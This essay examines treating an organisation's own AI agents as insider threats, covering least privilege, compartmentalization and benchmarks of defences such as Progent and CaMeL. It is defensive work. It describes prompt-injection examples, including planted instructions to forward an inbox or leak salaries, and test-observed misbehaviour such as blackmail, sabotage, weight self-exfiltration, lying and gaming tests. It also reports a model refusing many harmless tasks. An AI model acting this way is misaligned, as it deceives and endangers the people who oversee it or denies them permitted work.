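# Treating one's own AI model as an insider threat, and what it costs

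## What it means to treat a model as an insider threat

Treating a model as an insider threat means taking the same precautions against it that banks, intelligence services and nuclear sites take against their own staff. The problem arises when an organisation uses an AI agent, a model that acts through tools, on its own systems. The agent may run commands, edit files or send messages, and the access it needs for useful work also lets it do harm, as an employee's access does. Institutions that face this risk from staff try to hire honest people, but they do not rely on having succeeded. They limit what each employee can access, keep sensitive matters separate, require a second person to approve dangerous steps and monitor what people do.

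A software company might run a coding agent that can execute commands on the company's machines and read its repositories, which hold the source code and the history of every change. When an engineer reports a failing login test, the agent searches the code, edits a few files, reruns the tests and submits the change. Its credentials are much like an engineer's, and with them it could also delete a database, copy the source code to a stranger's server or leave a flaw in the login page for somebody to use later.

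### Who counts as an insider

*Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as "any person" who has or once had permission to use an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. An insider threat is the potential for that person to use the access or knowledge to harm the organisation. (Many writers say "insider risk" for much the same thing.) The harm can be unintentional. CISA counts the employee who ignores security updates, and the one who mistypes an address and sends a confidential document to a competitor, as well as the thief and the saboteur. NIST's *insider threat*, a glossary entry from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives a similar definition for national-security systems, covering harm that an insider does "wittingly or unwittingly".

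In *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), Paul Martin, a specialist in personnel security, and Sarah Mercer of the Alan Turing Institute define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. They add that the definition works for AI if one replaces "person" with "entity".

Under CISA's definition, leaving aside the word "person", the coding agent became an insider when the company issued its credentials, and so did every other agent there, however well behaved. Under Martin and Mercer's, the agent becomes an insider only when it exploits its access, or is set to, in ways that could do harm. Most agents would never qualify, and the security team's job is to find those that do. The British government's authority on personnel security has tried both approaches. Until 2023 it applied the word only to people who exploit their legitimate access, or intend to, for unauthorised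 purposes. Its newer definition includes anyone with authorised access or knowledge, which, as Martin and Mercer remark, makes everyone an insider.

The access definition suits machines better because it lets the company set an agent's safeguards when it issues the credentials, without first judging the agent's character, which nobody does well. Martin and Mercer concede that their own profession still lacks reliable predictors of which employees will turn against their employer, and that it is even harder to know what to look for in models. They consider four qualities by which people judge one another's trustworthiness, and think that integrity, competence and consistency apply to models reasonably well. The fourth, benign intentions, is what an employer worried about sabotage would most want to know about, but it applies less clearly because training and instructions shape what a model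 does.

### Mistake, hijacking and misalignment

The agent could harm the company in three ways. The most ordinary is a mistake. An engineer tells it to clear out old test data, and it deletes the live customer database because the two have similar names.

An outsider could also turn the agent against its operator by planting instructions in something it reads, perhaps a web page or the notes that come with a software library. Martin and Mercer give the example of a planted instruction to forget earlier instructions and hand over the salary details of all senior managers. They also mention a contractor who builds a hidden trigger into the system during development, before the customer installs it.

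A model may also be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developer or deployer did not intend. In a mild case, an agent that was rewarded in training for making tests pass might switch off the security check that the login test exercises and report success. In a severe case, the agent would work to keep its access and hide this from the engineers who could revoke it.

Specialists disagree about how much intention to read into a model's behaviour. Martin and Mercer argued in March 2025 that apparent deceit in a language model is an unintended product of statistical prediction, and that such models neither know nor care whether their statements are true. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memorandum from the AI Policy Network and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, treats the matter as more serious. It lists behaviours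 that researchers have seen in tests, including blackmail, sabotage, attempts by a model to copy its own weights elsewhere, and lying about its actions.

The company can set most of that argument aside, since losing a database does the same damage whatever the agent intended. But it does matter for security that a hijacked or misaligned agent may look for gaps in the safeguards, while an agent that simply makes a mistake will not. A safeguard that stops every accident can therefore fail completely against an agent that is trying to get around it.

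A company will not always know whether its model made a mistake, was hijacked or is misaligned. In SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), Rex Booth, security chief at the identity-software firm SailPoint, says that malice, simple error and a compromised account are very hard to tell apart when someone or something uses legitimate credentials. The right fix depends on the cause. A mistake may call for clearer instructions, a hijacking for tighter control over what the agent reads, and misalignment for retraining or withdrawing the model.

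### A rule for design

Assuming hostility means designing safeguards as if the model might be trying to cause harm. Engineers can follow this rule without believing that the model is hostile. Similarly, a bank may require two people to open its vault even if the manager believes, perhaps correctly, that both are honest.

A company that worries only about mistakes can have the agent ask itself "are you sure?" before deleting anything, let it write its own activity log, and accept its word that the tests passed. None of these would hinder a hostile agent. A company that treats the agent as an insider threat has a person or a separate program approve the deletion, sends the log to a machine the agent cannot alter, and runs the tests itself from a copy the agent has not touched. These stronger safeguards also catch many mistakes and hijackings, which makes the worst case convenient to design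 for. However, an accidental bug in code the agent was allowed to change can still pass through all of them.

The best-known statement of the rule is *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026), by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. He explicitly sets aside the problem of alignment and asks companies to treat advanced models as insider risks, "not because they are necessarily malicious" but because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control. He argues against simply relying on the supplier's word because nobody can yet trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or weight settings, whereas engineers could trace a fault in ordinary software to a line of code. He therefore concludes, "We must assume a model is compromised and contain it from the start."

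For Nadella this means that the controls on what a model can access and do must sit outside the model. Since the 1970s, security engineers have held that a program must not be able to bypass or tamper with the mechanism that enforces its permissions. Telling the coding agent "do not touch the payment system" is only a request, so the control has to be credentials that do not give it access to that system. In *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, the technology adviser Neely (2026) makes the same point by analogy with a brilliant analyst, who does not get signing rights on the treasury account just by being brilliant, because capability and delegated authority are separate questions.

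### Security against outsiders and security against insiders

Companies use different methods to protect themselves from their customers and from their engineers. Customers may number in the millions and some are certainly crooks, so the company gives each of them very little access, such as a login form and a page showing their own orders. Code enforces these limits without anyone watching, so a customer can't see another customer's records, whatever they type into the form. Security against outsiders consists mostly of fixed, automatic barriers like this.

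Engineers could bypass those barriers, since they write them. They need to read and change the whole system, and no fixed rule allows every useful change while blocking every harmful one. So the company relies on colleagues to review each change before it goes live, and requires two engineers to approve a sensitive command. Anyone who abuses their access may lose their job or face prosecution. Security against insiders works partly because there are few insiders, and partly because an engineer who is caught doesn't usually get another try.

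The line between insiders and outsiders is blurry. Security staff investigate odd customer behaviour by hand, and sensible companies give engineers a set of safe, ready-made commands so that they seldom need direct access to customer data. The coding agent fits neither group comfortably. It seems to need something like an engineer's access to do an engineer's job, although specialists dispute how much, and copies of it can be as numerous as outsiders. If a company runs a hundred copies that each submit twenty changes a day, and a careful review takes fifteen minutes, the reviews would take 500 hours a day, or the full working time of more than sixty engineers. The company then has to guard against misuse of an insider's broad access without being able to count on having only a few insiders to watch.

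### How a model differs from an employee

The hundred copies also share their weights, the learned parameters that determine how a model behaves. If one of a hundred engineers leaks the source code, the company can dismiss that engineer and keep the other ninety-nine. If one copy of the agent leaks it, the other copies would probably do the same in the same circumstances, so there is little point in singling out that copy, and any fix to the model applies to all of them. Review between copies is also weaker than review between colleagues, because copies of one model tend to fail alike. Two engineers have different blind spots and interests, and would have to negotiate before they could defraud their employer together. Nadella therefore wants no model to verify its own work, and no important outcome to depend on a single model.

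An AI agent's speed leaves people less time to intervene. If a person copies files out of a company over several weeks, the security team has several weeks to notice, but an agent may finish before a reviewer has opened the first alert. As Martin and Mercer point out, organisations choose AI systems over people because of this same speed and because the systems can process far more information, so the systems tend to be given large-scale access to do their work.

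The prospect of dismissal or prison does much to keep employees honest, but an agent has no career or liberty to lose. Martin and Mercer note that it is unclear whether an AI could meaningfully answer for its actions, and that nobody has agreed who should answer instead. CISA reports that many malicious insiders want to "get even" over a missed promotion, a bonus or a dismissal. An agent has no such career grievances, so it lacks that motive, but managers also lose the warning signs they know how to read.

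A company can monitor and test its AI agent far more thoroughly than an employer can monitor and test an employee. It can record every file the agent opens and every command it runs. It can also place the agent in the same staged situation a thousand times and count how often it misbehaves. Martin and Mercer suggest that, with enough resources, an evaluator might assess a model in a day, whereas a sound judgement of a person takes much longer. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and the company can read it. Nadella considers access to this reasoning non-negotiable but the reasoning itself undependable, because developers do not yet know how to make it consistently faithful to what the model does. However, Martin and Mercer add that a model's training data probably includes every publicly known insider case, including how the culprits tried to avoid notice.

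### Who recommends the approach

Pistillo and colleagues addressed their June 2026 memorandum to the US government. They reduce the official definitions of an insider threat to two elements: authorised access, and actions that can damage national security, whether intentional or not. They argue that models now meet the first. The Department of War runs models on classified networks, and its GenAI.mil service has passed 1.3 million users. For the second, they rely on the test behaviours already described, a few anomalies in actual use, and plain mistakes that could expose classified material. They caution that models may not behave in deployment as they do in staged adversarial tests.

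From this, Pistillo and colleagues conclude that the risk from models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from staff. They identify a coverage gap, because most of the rules still define an insider as "a person" or as "personnel". "Indistinguishable" is a fair description of the harm, since a leaked file does the same damage whoever sent it, but it overstates how well measures designed for people would work on models. Of the measures they would adapt, monitoring activity on classified networks needs almost no change, and vetting can become adversarial testing in the setting where the model will work. But agencies also try to engage an employee who seems to be heading towards a damaging act, and it is hard to see what that would mean for an agent. Pistillo and colleagues leave it out of their minimum list for models, which consists of adversarial testing, continuous monitoring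 that reports and blocks misaligned actions, and control measures that prevent harm even when a model has got past the other two.

After the essay appeared on 10 October 2026, Nadella took its argument to business audiences. In a conversation recorded on 2 November for a Commonwealth Bank event in Sydney, he put it more cautiously: "We need to treat some of these models as insider risk." The Queenslander's *Aussie firms cautioned on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the remark on 18 November. The essay had covered frontier models in general, whether their weights are open or closed, and Nadella did not explain then which models "some" leaves out. Microsoft sells companies the identity and monitoring software that this approach requires, which is a reason to examine the argument itself as well as who makes it.

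Government agencies have adopted part of this approach. In May 2026, security agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand issued joint guidance on adopting AI agents (CISA, 2026). According to TinyFish, a company that builds such agents, the guidance tells organisations to assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly" and to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency. This is a weaker assumption than hostility, because an agent can behave unexpectedly without looking for ways around its safeguards. In September, CISA revised its guide to insider threats for the first time since 2020. SecureWorld reported that the new material on AI concerns people who use AI to deceive employees and does not cover agents as insiders. Booth argued that agents now belong in that category, but CISA's published definition of an insider still begins with "any person".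 In October, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reported that three US agencies had published ten voluntary practices for incidents with rogue agents, from preparation to reporting.

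## Least privilege: limiting what the model can reach

Least privilege means giving each user and program "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", as Saltzer and Schroeder put it in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). It was one of their eight design principles for computers that many people share, and its main purpose was to limit the damage from accidents. A program that can write to only three files can ruin only those three. If someone misuses a privilege, investigators also have fewer programs to examine. In one of the paper's examples, an airline might let a reservation agent book and cancel seats but not print a passenger list, so a police request for the list would have to go to a manager.

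Two of their other principles make this one enforceable. "Fail-safe defaults" means that access starts at nothing and each permission needs a reason. If the person writing the rules forgets a file that a program needs, the program fails and its user complains, whereas when access is open by default, a file that somebody forgot to close stays open and probably nobody notices. "Complete mediation" means that the system checks every access to every object, including kinds of access it has approved before.

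US government agencies follow the same rule today. Control AC-6 in NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, allows only the access necessary for assigned tasks. It covers users and "processes acting on behalf of users", which describes an AI agent well. An addition, AC-6(8), prevents chosen software from running with higher privileges than the person who runs it. FedRAMP's *Access Control*, part of the rules for cloud services that the government uses, extends this to all software that lacks a documented exception. An agent with every permission its user has would comply with AC-6(8), but it would probably break AC-6 itself, since few tasks need all of a person's access.

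*Baseline Security Controls*, a list from the American research organisation RAND, explicitly applies the principle to language models. It recommends giving each application a separate token with minimum privileges, and limiting a model's access to internal services "to mitigate insider threats".

### Issuing access to an agent

To follow the principle, the software company would start by giving its coding agent a separate account. If the agent works under an engineer's login, the logs can't show which of the two deleted a table, and the company can't revoke the agent's access without also revoking the engineer's. The account should also record whom the agent is working for. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and argues that people should be able to trace each consequential action to a human, confine it to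 what that human delegated, and contest it afterwards. It finds few documented deployments that reliably do all three.

When the engineer assigns a job, a separate service issues the agent a credential for that job alone. A valid credential doesn't prove that the engineer delegated a particular action, so Surapani and colleagues want the system to check each tool call as it happens. If the agent hands part of the job to another agent, it should pass on no more authority than it holds, and preferably less.

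The credential names both the resources and the operations it covers, for example reading one repository and writing to one branch of it. Coarse limits work badly because a permission to "use email" lets the model send a note to the engineer but also send the customer list to a stranger. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) compares its own system, which also checks the details of each call, with a defence that only switches whole tools on or off. Under the cruder defence, the model completed less legitimate work and more attacks succeeded. Even detailed limits on single calls miss harm that builds up over many calls. A model whose job may include reading a customer record could steal a million of them by reading one at a time. Surapani and colleagues list the lack of limits on such accumulation among the main gaps in existing systems.

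An agent's credential should expire when the job ends. NIST asks organisations to review privileges periodically, because people's duties change, and to act when an account is no longer needed. An agent's duties change with every job, perhaps several times an hour. Human review can't keep up with that, so expiry has to remove most of the access an agent no longer needs.

Sometimes the company will want to take access back sooner. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that the owner of a sensitive file may not want to wait for a user to finish with it, but withdrawing access immediately may badly disrupt the user's work. An agent that loses access halfway through rearranging a database could leave the data unusable. They also warned that a system that stores the result of an earlier check must update it when the permission changes. Otherwise the agent could keep using a credential after the company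 revokes it.

### A failing test in the payments repository

Suppose an engineer asks the agent to fix a failing test in the company's payments code repository. The quickest way to start is to run the agent on the engineer's laptop, where it inherits all of the engineer's permissions. The access listed in this table is invented but typical of such a company.

| | What the task needs | What the engineer's login adds | What the difference exposes |
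|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Read the payments repository and write to one new branch | Write access to forty other repositories and the right to merge changes | The source code of every product, and a chance to ship a flaw |
| Data | Made-up payment records | Read access to the live database, for debugging | Customers' names and purchases |
| Keys | A key to the payment processor's test service | The live key, in a settings file | Refunds and transfers of real money |
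| Network | An internal store of software libraries | The company network and the open internet | A way to send code or data out |
| Messages | A note attached to the change | Email and chat in the engineer's name | Requests that colleagues would trust |
| Time | About an hour | Until the engineer changes jobs | All of the above, long after the test passes |

Nothing in the third column helps fix the test as the engineer described it. The engineer has this access for other work, such as investigating a failed refund at two in the morning.

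An agent with the narrow credential can still do harm. It can write a flaw into the payments code, which its job requires it to edit, or weaken the test until it passes. Narrower permissions prevent neither, so somebody else has to review the change.

The company also has to work out what the agent could reach indirectly. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrated the problem by asking whether a user named O'Hara could get at file X. Checking O'Hara's current permissions doesn't fully answer this, because O'Hara may be able to change the file's permissions, or change who may change them. In the payments repository, a file the agent can edit may tell the build system which commands to run. If the build system holds the live key, the agent in effect holds it too. Security engineers call a program in the build system's position a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone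 who lacks it.

### Why agents are harder to restrict than ordinary programs

An ordinary program does much the same things each time it runs, so its developer can list the files and services it uses. This method doesn't suit language models because, as *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) puts it, the model "represents all possible programs at once". The same agent might fix a test in the morning and draft a contract in the afternoon. An agent typically has access to all its tools whether or not the current task needs them.

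Even for a single task, it's often unclear what access the model will need until the work is under way. The payments test may be failing because a colleague changed how a shared currency library rounds half-pennies, and that library is in another repository. The engineer didn't know this when assigning the job, and might have fixed the test themselves if they had.

Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to do whatever a certain email says. The email contains a to-do list that requires the agent to summarise recent messages and post the summary on Slack, a workplace chat service. No one knows that the agent needs Slack until it reads the email. But one of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The agent learns of both the Slack task and the forwarding instruction by reading text that a tool has returned, and a safeguard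 has to allow the first and refuse the second.

Models can't yet be relied on to use only the access they need when permissions are loose. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) introduces *ToolPrivBench*, a benchmark that offers agents tools with different privileges where the weaker tool is enough for the job. Across eight domains, mainstream agents commonly chose the stronger tool, and did so more often after the weaker one failed temporarily. Instructions to prefer the weaker tool helped only a little after such failures, but extra training helped substantially.

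There is therefore good reason to enforce least privilege outside the model, and *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) notes that most research does so. One way is to hide tools. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) treats every tool a model can see as authority the model already holds, and proposes revealing a high-risk tool only when the task reaches a step that needs it and the agent is authorised to use it.

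### Fixed, requested and inferred access

Administrators can fix an agent's access in advance by writing a role for it, such as "repairs tests in payments". The agent can't use persuasion to get more access than the role allows. But if a repair needs the currency library and the role doesn't cover it, the safeguard will refuse a legitimate action, which is called a false denial. The agent may then give up, or copy the rounding code into the payments repository and create a new problem. Administrators will be tempted to widen the role after every complaint, and they won't get complaints that it is too wide. Shi and colleagues observe that a policy loose enough for every task won't stop attacks, while one written for a single task is too restrictive for the others.

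If the agent can request more access, it can ask for the library when it discovers the need. Reviewing requests takes a person's time and attention. Someone who has approved forty sensible requests in a morning may not read the next one, and requiring approval for every call would defeat most of the purpose of having an agent. The approver also relies on the agent's own account of why it needs the access, and a hijacked or hostile agent can write as reasonable a request as an honest one.

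The remaining option is to have software infer the necessary access from the task. A language model reads the engineer's request and writes permissions to fit each job, which takes little effort. But the model may misread the request, or planted text may mislead it. If it shares weights with the agent, it may also have the same faults.

Progent combines inference with requests. A model reads the user's task and writes an initial policy, a list of rules that each name a tool and the arguments it may be given. One rule might allow Slack messages only to the user "alice". Conventional software checks each call against the list and blocks anything that matches no rule. As the agent learns more, the model proposes changes to the policy. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then checks whether the new policy would allow any call that the old one blocks. If so, the change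 requires approval. Otherwise, it takes effect automatically.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with OpenAI's GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel and office tasks while attackers plant instructions in the material the agents read. The attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% with Progent. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent reduced the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. On both benchmarks, the agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it.

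They also compared ways of handling policy changes on AgentDojo. Keeping the initial policy fixed stopped many attacks, since many requests make clear what the agent will need. Automatically approving every change improved both security and task completion over the fixed policy, because the model could tighten the rules as well as loosen them as it learned more. Refusing every expansion of the agent's permissions was the safest automatic setting. With a human reviewer, no attack succeeded.

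That last result assumes a reviewer with strong security awareness who rejects every malicious recipient, and real reviewers will do worse. Only 6% of policy changes needed approval, but the experiment allowed all non-sensitive, read-only tools from the start, so agents didn't have to request them. A company worried about leaks would want to restrict reading too, and its reviewers would probably have more requests to handle.

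The 1.0% figure comes from the setting that approves everything without human review, so it depends heavily on the policy-writing model not proposing harmful permissions. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises this dependence, noting that Progent's guarantees are only as good as its policies and that hostile text in a tool's output could lead the system to relax them. When Shi and colleagues tested attacks on the policy-writing step, the attack success rate rose only marginally.

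### What restriction costs in completed tasks

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, fixes more in advance than Progent does. A privileged model receives the user's request, but none of the emails or web pages, and writes a short program that specifies which tools to call and in what order. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted material and extracts what the program needs, such as a date or an address. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and can check a security policy before each call. An instruction planted in the untrusted material can't add a step to the program, though it may still spoil a summary.

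*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance on AgentDojo as comparable to an unprotected agent's. Newer measurements are less favourable. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models in systems where a lead agent delegates work to specialised agents. They used 112 industrial-maintenance tasks from AssetOpsBench, such as finding which sensors could reveal an overheating compressor, and 97 tasks from MultiAgentDojo, their adaptation of AgentDojo. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model completed when there was no attack, both without CaMeL and with every agent running its own copy of it.

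| Model | AssetOpsBench, no CaMeL | AssetOpsBench, CaMeL | MultiAgentDojo, no CaMeL | MultiAgentDojo, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4 | 67.0 | 69.1 | 53.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5 | 82.1 | 86.6 | 73.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2 | 64.3 | 78.4 | 38.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9 | 55.4 | 76.3 | 42.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3 | 20.5 | 27.8 | 13.4 |

Every model completed fewer tasks with CaMeL, and completion rates on AssetOpsBench fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points. Most failures occurred because the agent committed to a plan before seeing the data. An ordinary agent can call another tool when it finds something unexpected, but a CaMeL agent can only follow branches already in its program.

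Peters-Gill and colleagues conclude that stronger models tend to lose less performance under the restriction. GPT-5.5 fits this pattern well, but Fable 5 lost 21 points on AssetOpsBench, more than the older GPT-4.1 did. Fable 5's MultiAgentDojo scores are low partly because it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks; its score on the other 45 fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%. Most of these figures have margins of error of roughly six to ten points, so the trend is plausible but not firmly established.

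CaMeL reduced the average success rate of attacks on MultiAgentDojo from 12.9% to 0.2%. An extended version that also protects communication between agents reduced it to zero, but lowered scores on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 points on average. Nearly all of the reduction in successful attacks came from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, so on this benchmark CaMeL lowered its task completion by 13 points with no measured security gain. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution against relying on that resistance, because attackers who adapt their methods have succeeded against every frontier model tested in a large public competition.

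A company might also face larger losses than these. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any security policies, so their figures include only the losses from planning ahead. Rules about which data may go where would probably block some additional legitimate work.

Most tests of these systems measure how well they resist hijacking and assume that the model itself is trying to do the user's task. A hostile model could misuse the jobs these systems give it. In CaMeL, the privileged model writes the program, and the interpreter would run a harmful program unless a policy forbade it. In Progent, a model writes the initial policy, and a person checks it only in the manual setting. A company that assumes its model is hostile would have to take both jobs away from it or have something independent check the results. By contrast, withholding credentials works whatever the agent intends. If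 the payments agent has no live key and no way to reach one, it can't issue refunds.

A test for a company that treats its own model as an insider threat would measure how much harm an agent could still do with the access it has left. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* mentions a benchmark called Ajar that does part of this by measuring how much privilege a defence leaves the agent.

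### How much access a useful agent needs

Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI control (staying safe even if a model is trying to cause harm), doubts that narrow access will be practical. In *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans*, he reports that security staff at AI companies often imagine restricting AI agents that do engineering and research to small, locked-down systems. He guesses that these agents will need wide-ranging access, like the people who do those jobs now. If so, fixed barriers won't be enough. He says he isn't sure he is right and that it is very important to find out.

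A commenter on the post supported his view, arguing that a person has to step in wherever an agent lacks an employee's privileges, and that person becomes a bottleneck. The commenter considered dividing the work among agents with different permissions, one to write code, another to review it and a third to guard sensitive data. But a single agent that does the whole job would probably work better and cost less, so companies would be drawn to it.

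Others replied that companies already resist this temptation with people. Developers could release features faster if they had full control of the live servers and the customer database, but most software companies don't give it to them. One commenter guessed that a company could get at least 80% of the benefit from no more than 20% of the access, with the agent asking when it needs more. Another argued that employees have broad roles partly because a person would quit a job that meant repeating one step a thousand times and asking permission each time, while an agent wouldn't.

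The comparison with human developers is weaker than it looks, because even a developer who can't touch the live database has far more access than any one task requires. Shlegeris expects agents to need roughly that much access. The point about boredom is stronger. If companies give people standing access mainly because granting new permissions for every task would be tedious, software that issues credentials in seconds removes much of the reason for it. Someone or something must still decide whether to grant each request, though, and the Progent results show that the outcome depends heavily on who or what decides.

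The main disagreement, raised in a further comment, may be over whether many short-lived agents can do most valuable work in pieces or whether much of it needs one agent that remembers a project for weeks. A short-lived agent needs access only to its piece, while an agent that runs a whole project may, over time, need access to all of them. Revoking each permission after use would limit what that agent can reach at any moment, but not what it has already read.

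The measurements so far support narrow access for short, well-described tasks, at least where the permissions can change as the work proceeds. They provide little evidence about engineering work that lasts a month. A company could test this directly by giving the same agent several hundred real jobs from its backlog, from small repairs to projects that take weeks. It would run the jobs once with an engineer's full access, once with a fixed role and once with credentials issued for each task, and count completed jobs, false denials and the hours people spent on access requests.

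A cheaper study would use the logs of agents that already have broad access. For each job, researchers would record which resources the agent used and whether anyone could have predicted them from the original request. If most jobs used a small, predictable set, the commenter's 80% would look about right. If the set were small but unpredictable, narrow access would be possible but would depend on fast, careful approval. If long jobs regularly used a large share of what an engineer can reach, and did worse without it, Shlegeris would be right. Even then, the company would learn only how much narrow access hurts its agents' work, not whether it would accept that loss while its competitors gave their agents access to everything.

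## Compartmentalization: dividing information and systems

Compartmentalization means dividing information and systems so that access to one part gives no access to the others. An agent that needs wide access for a month-long project probably still doesn't need access to the whole company. Least privilege limits access to what a task needs, whereas engineers who compartmentalize assume that an agent has already gone wrong and ask how much it could reach.

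A company can restrict an agent's permissions without compartmentalizing its systems, or compartmentalize without restricting permissions. Suppose the coding agent has a narrow credential for the payments repository but runs on a server that also stores the credentials of ninety-nine other copies. If it found a way to read the server's files, it could use all one hundred credentials. Alternatively, the company could give the agent full control of a machine that holds only the payments code and connects to nothing else. The agent would then have far more access than it needs to fix a test, but it couldn't damage any other product. A sealed machine like this suits long projects because nobody has to predict each permission the agent will need, only which part of the company it will work in.

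### Need-to-know and separate networks

Governments compartmentalize information through the need-to-know rule, under which even a trusted employee learns a secret only if the job requires it. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, applied the rule unusually widely. According to a history by the National Counterintelligence Center, its regulations limited each person to the information necessary for the job and put employees in small teams that could not inspect or discuss one another's work. The Army also divided plant blueprints so that no reader could infer much about the whole. It had equipment manufactured in one place and assembled in another, and told plant managers to split orders for raw materials among several suppliers.

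Organisations put sensitive systems on a separate network with no route to the internet or the ordinary office network. A stolen password is then useless to anyone who can't reach that network, and an agent inside it has no easy way to send out what it steals. The drawback is that staff have to carry data in and out by hand or pass it through a checkpoint.

### Compartments for agents

For agents, the company has to separate memory, credentials, workspaces and messages. Memory is easy to overlook. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency distinguishes short-term memory, which lasts for one session, from long-term memory, which an agent can use across sessions and tasks. If all copies share a long-term memory, an instruction planted during a payments job could influence a copy working on the login page a week later. OWASP (2025), a security non-profit, lists poisoned memory among its ten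 main risks for agents and notes that such poisoning has changed agents' behaviour long after the original interaction.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) found no deliberate isolation between tasks in the agents it studied. An operating system stops one program from reading another's memory, but a language model usually keeps everything it has read during a session in a single context. The paper proposes giving each tool call a fresh context with only the data for that operation.

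*Agyn* (2026), which describes an open-source platform for running agents, shows how a company might separate the rest. Each agent runs in its own container, a walled-off environment on a shared machine, and receives its own cryptographic identity when it starts. The programs that operate its tools run in separate containers. Each password goes only to the container that needs it, usually the tool's, so the model can use a database without holding the password. Agents can read only the message threads they take part in.

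Limits on messages matter because an agent in one compartment may be able to persuade an agent in another to do something the first agent can't. OWASP reports cases in which forged messages misdirected whole groups of agents. According to Insurance Business' *Five Eyes warning*, joint guidance from security agencies in May 2026 calls for clear divisions between agents and between functions, and separate domains for higher-risk agents.

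Compartmentalization seems to add only modest computing overhead. IsolateGPT, for example, lets third-party components interact only through interfaces with set permissions, and *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that this design added less than 30% overhead on most of the queries tested. The larger drawback is probably that agents with less context and memory may be less useful, as *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) points out.

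Compartments work better against hijacking than against misalignment. An attacker who plants an instruction in the payments code hijacks only the copies of the model that read it. But if the model is misaligned, the copies in every compartment share the fault, and each may leak the part of the source code it can access. Compartments would still make it harder for the copies to plan together, or to combine a key from one compartment with code from another, but they would no longer cap the total loss. Running different models in different compartments would help if the models don't fail in the same way.

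### Twelve repositories in four compartments

Suppose a company splits its twelve repositories at random into four compartments of three. A compromised agent can then reach three repositories instead of twelve. However, some tasks involve two repositories, such as fixing a payments test that fails because of a change in the currency library. If the pairs are random, the chance that both repositories are in the same compartment is 2 in 11, or about 18%, because only two of the other eleven repositories share a compartment with the first. The other 82% of two-repository tasks need a handoff, in which the agent asks someone in another compartment to do part of the work. For tasks that involve three random repositories, the chance that all three are in the same compartment is 1 in 55.

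The company could choose larger or smaller compartments:

| Compartments | Repositories one breach can reach | Two-repository tasks that need a handoff |
|---|---|---|
| One of twelve | 12 | 0% |
| Two of six | 6 | 55% |
| Three of four | 4 | 73% |
| Four of three | 3 | 82% |
| Six of two | 2 | 91% |
| Twelve of one | 1 | 100% |

If the company draws compartment boundaries at random, each repository it puts out of a breach's reach adds about nine percentage points to the share of tasks that need a handoff. This holds whether compartments shrink from twelve repositories to six or from three to two, so no compartment size offers a better trade-off than another.

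Real work doesn't pair repositories at random, so the company can need far fewer handoffs if it chooses the boundaries well. Suppose four teams have three repositories each, and the company finds in its records that 70% of two-repository changes stay within one team's repositories. If it gives each team its own compartment, only 30% of these changes need a handoff, and a breach still reaches only three repositories. If the company's agents submit 2,000 changes a day and a tenth of them involve two repositories, that means 60 handoffs a day instead of about 164.

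The repositories that people most often change together may also be the most dangerous to put in the same compartment. For example, the payments team might own both the code that issues refunds and the code that checks them for fraud. An agent that can edit both could create a false refund and disable the check that would catch it. The company might therefore put the fraud checks in another compartment and accept the extra handoffs.

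The currency library poses a different problem because every team uses it. Letting every compartment read it but only one change it removes many handoffs, but a flaw that an agent plants there will spread to every product that installs the next version. Counting repositories would then badly understate a breach's reach. Someone outside that compartment should check each new version before other compartments use it.

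### The dispute over secrecy in the Manhattan Project

Manhattan Project scientists argued about compartmentalization throughout the war and after it. The physicist Leo Szilard told a congressional committee that compartmentalization had kept the project from realising that it could produce enough uranium-235 for bombs. Szilard said they could have had it eighteen months earlier, but nobody put two and two together because "the two two's were in a different compartment". The physicist Edward Condon decided after a month at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, that he would be more useful at his old employer. He said the security policy had a morbidly depressing effect on him.

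General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, considered compartmentalization "the very heart of security". He denied that it slowed the work and thought it greatly improved efficiency by making people "stick to their knitting", since the project existed to produce a bomb, not to satisfy its scientists' curiosity.

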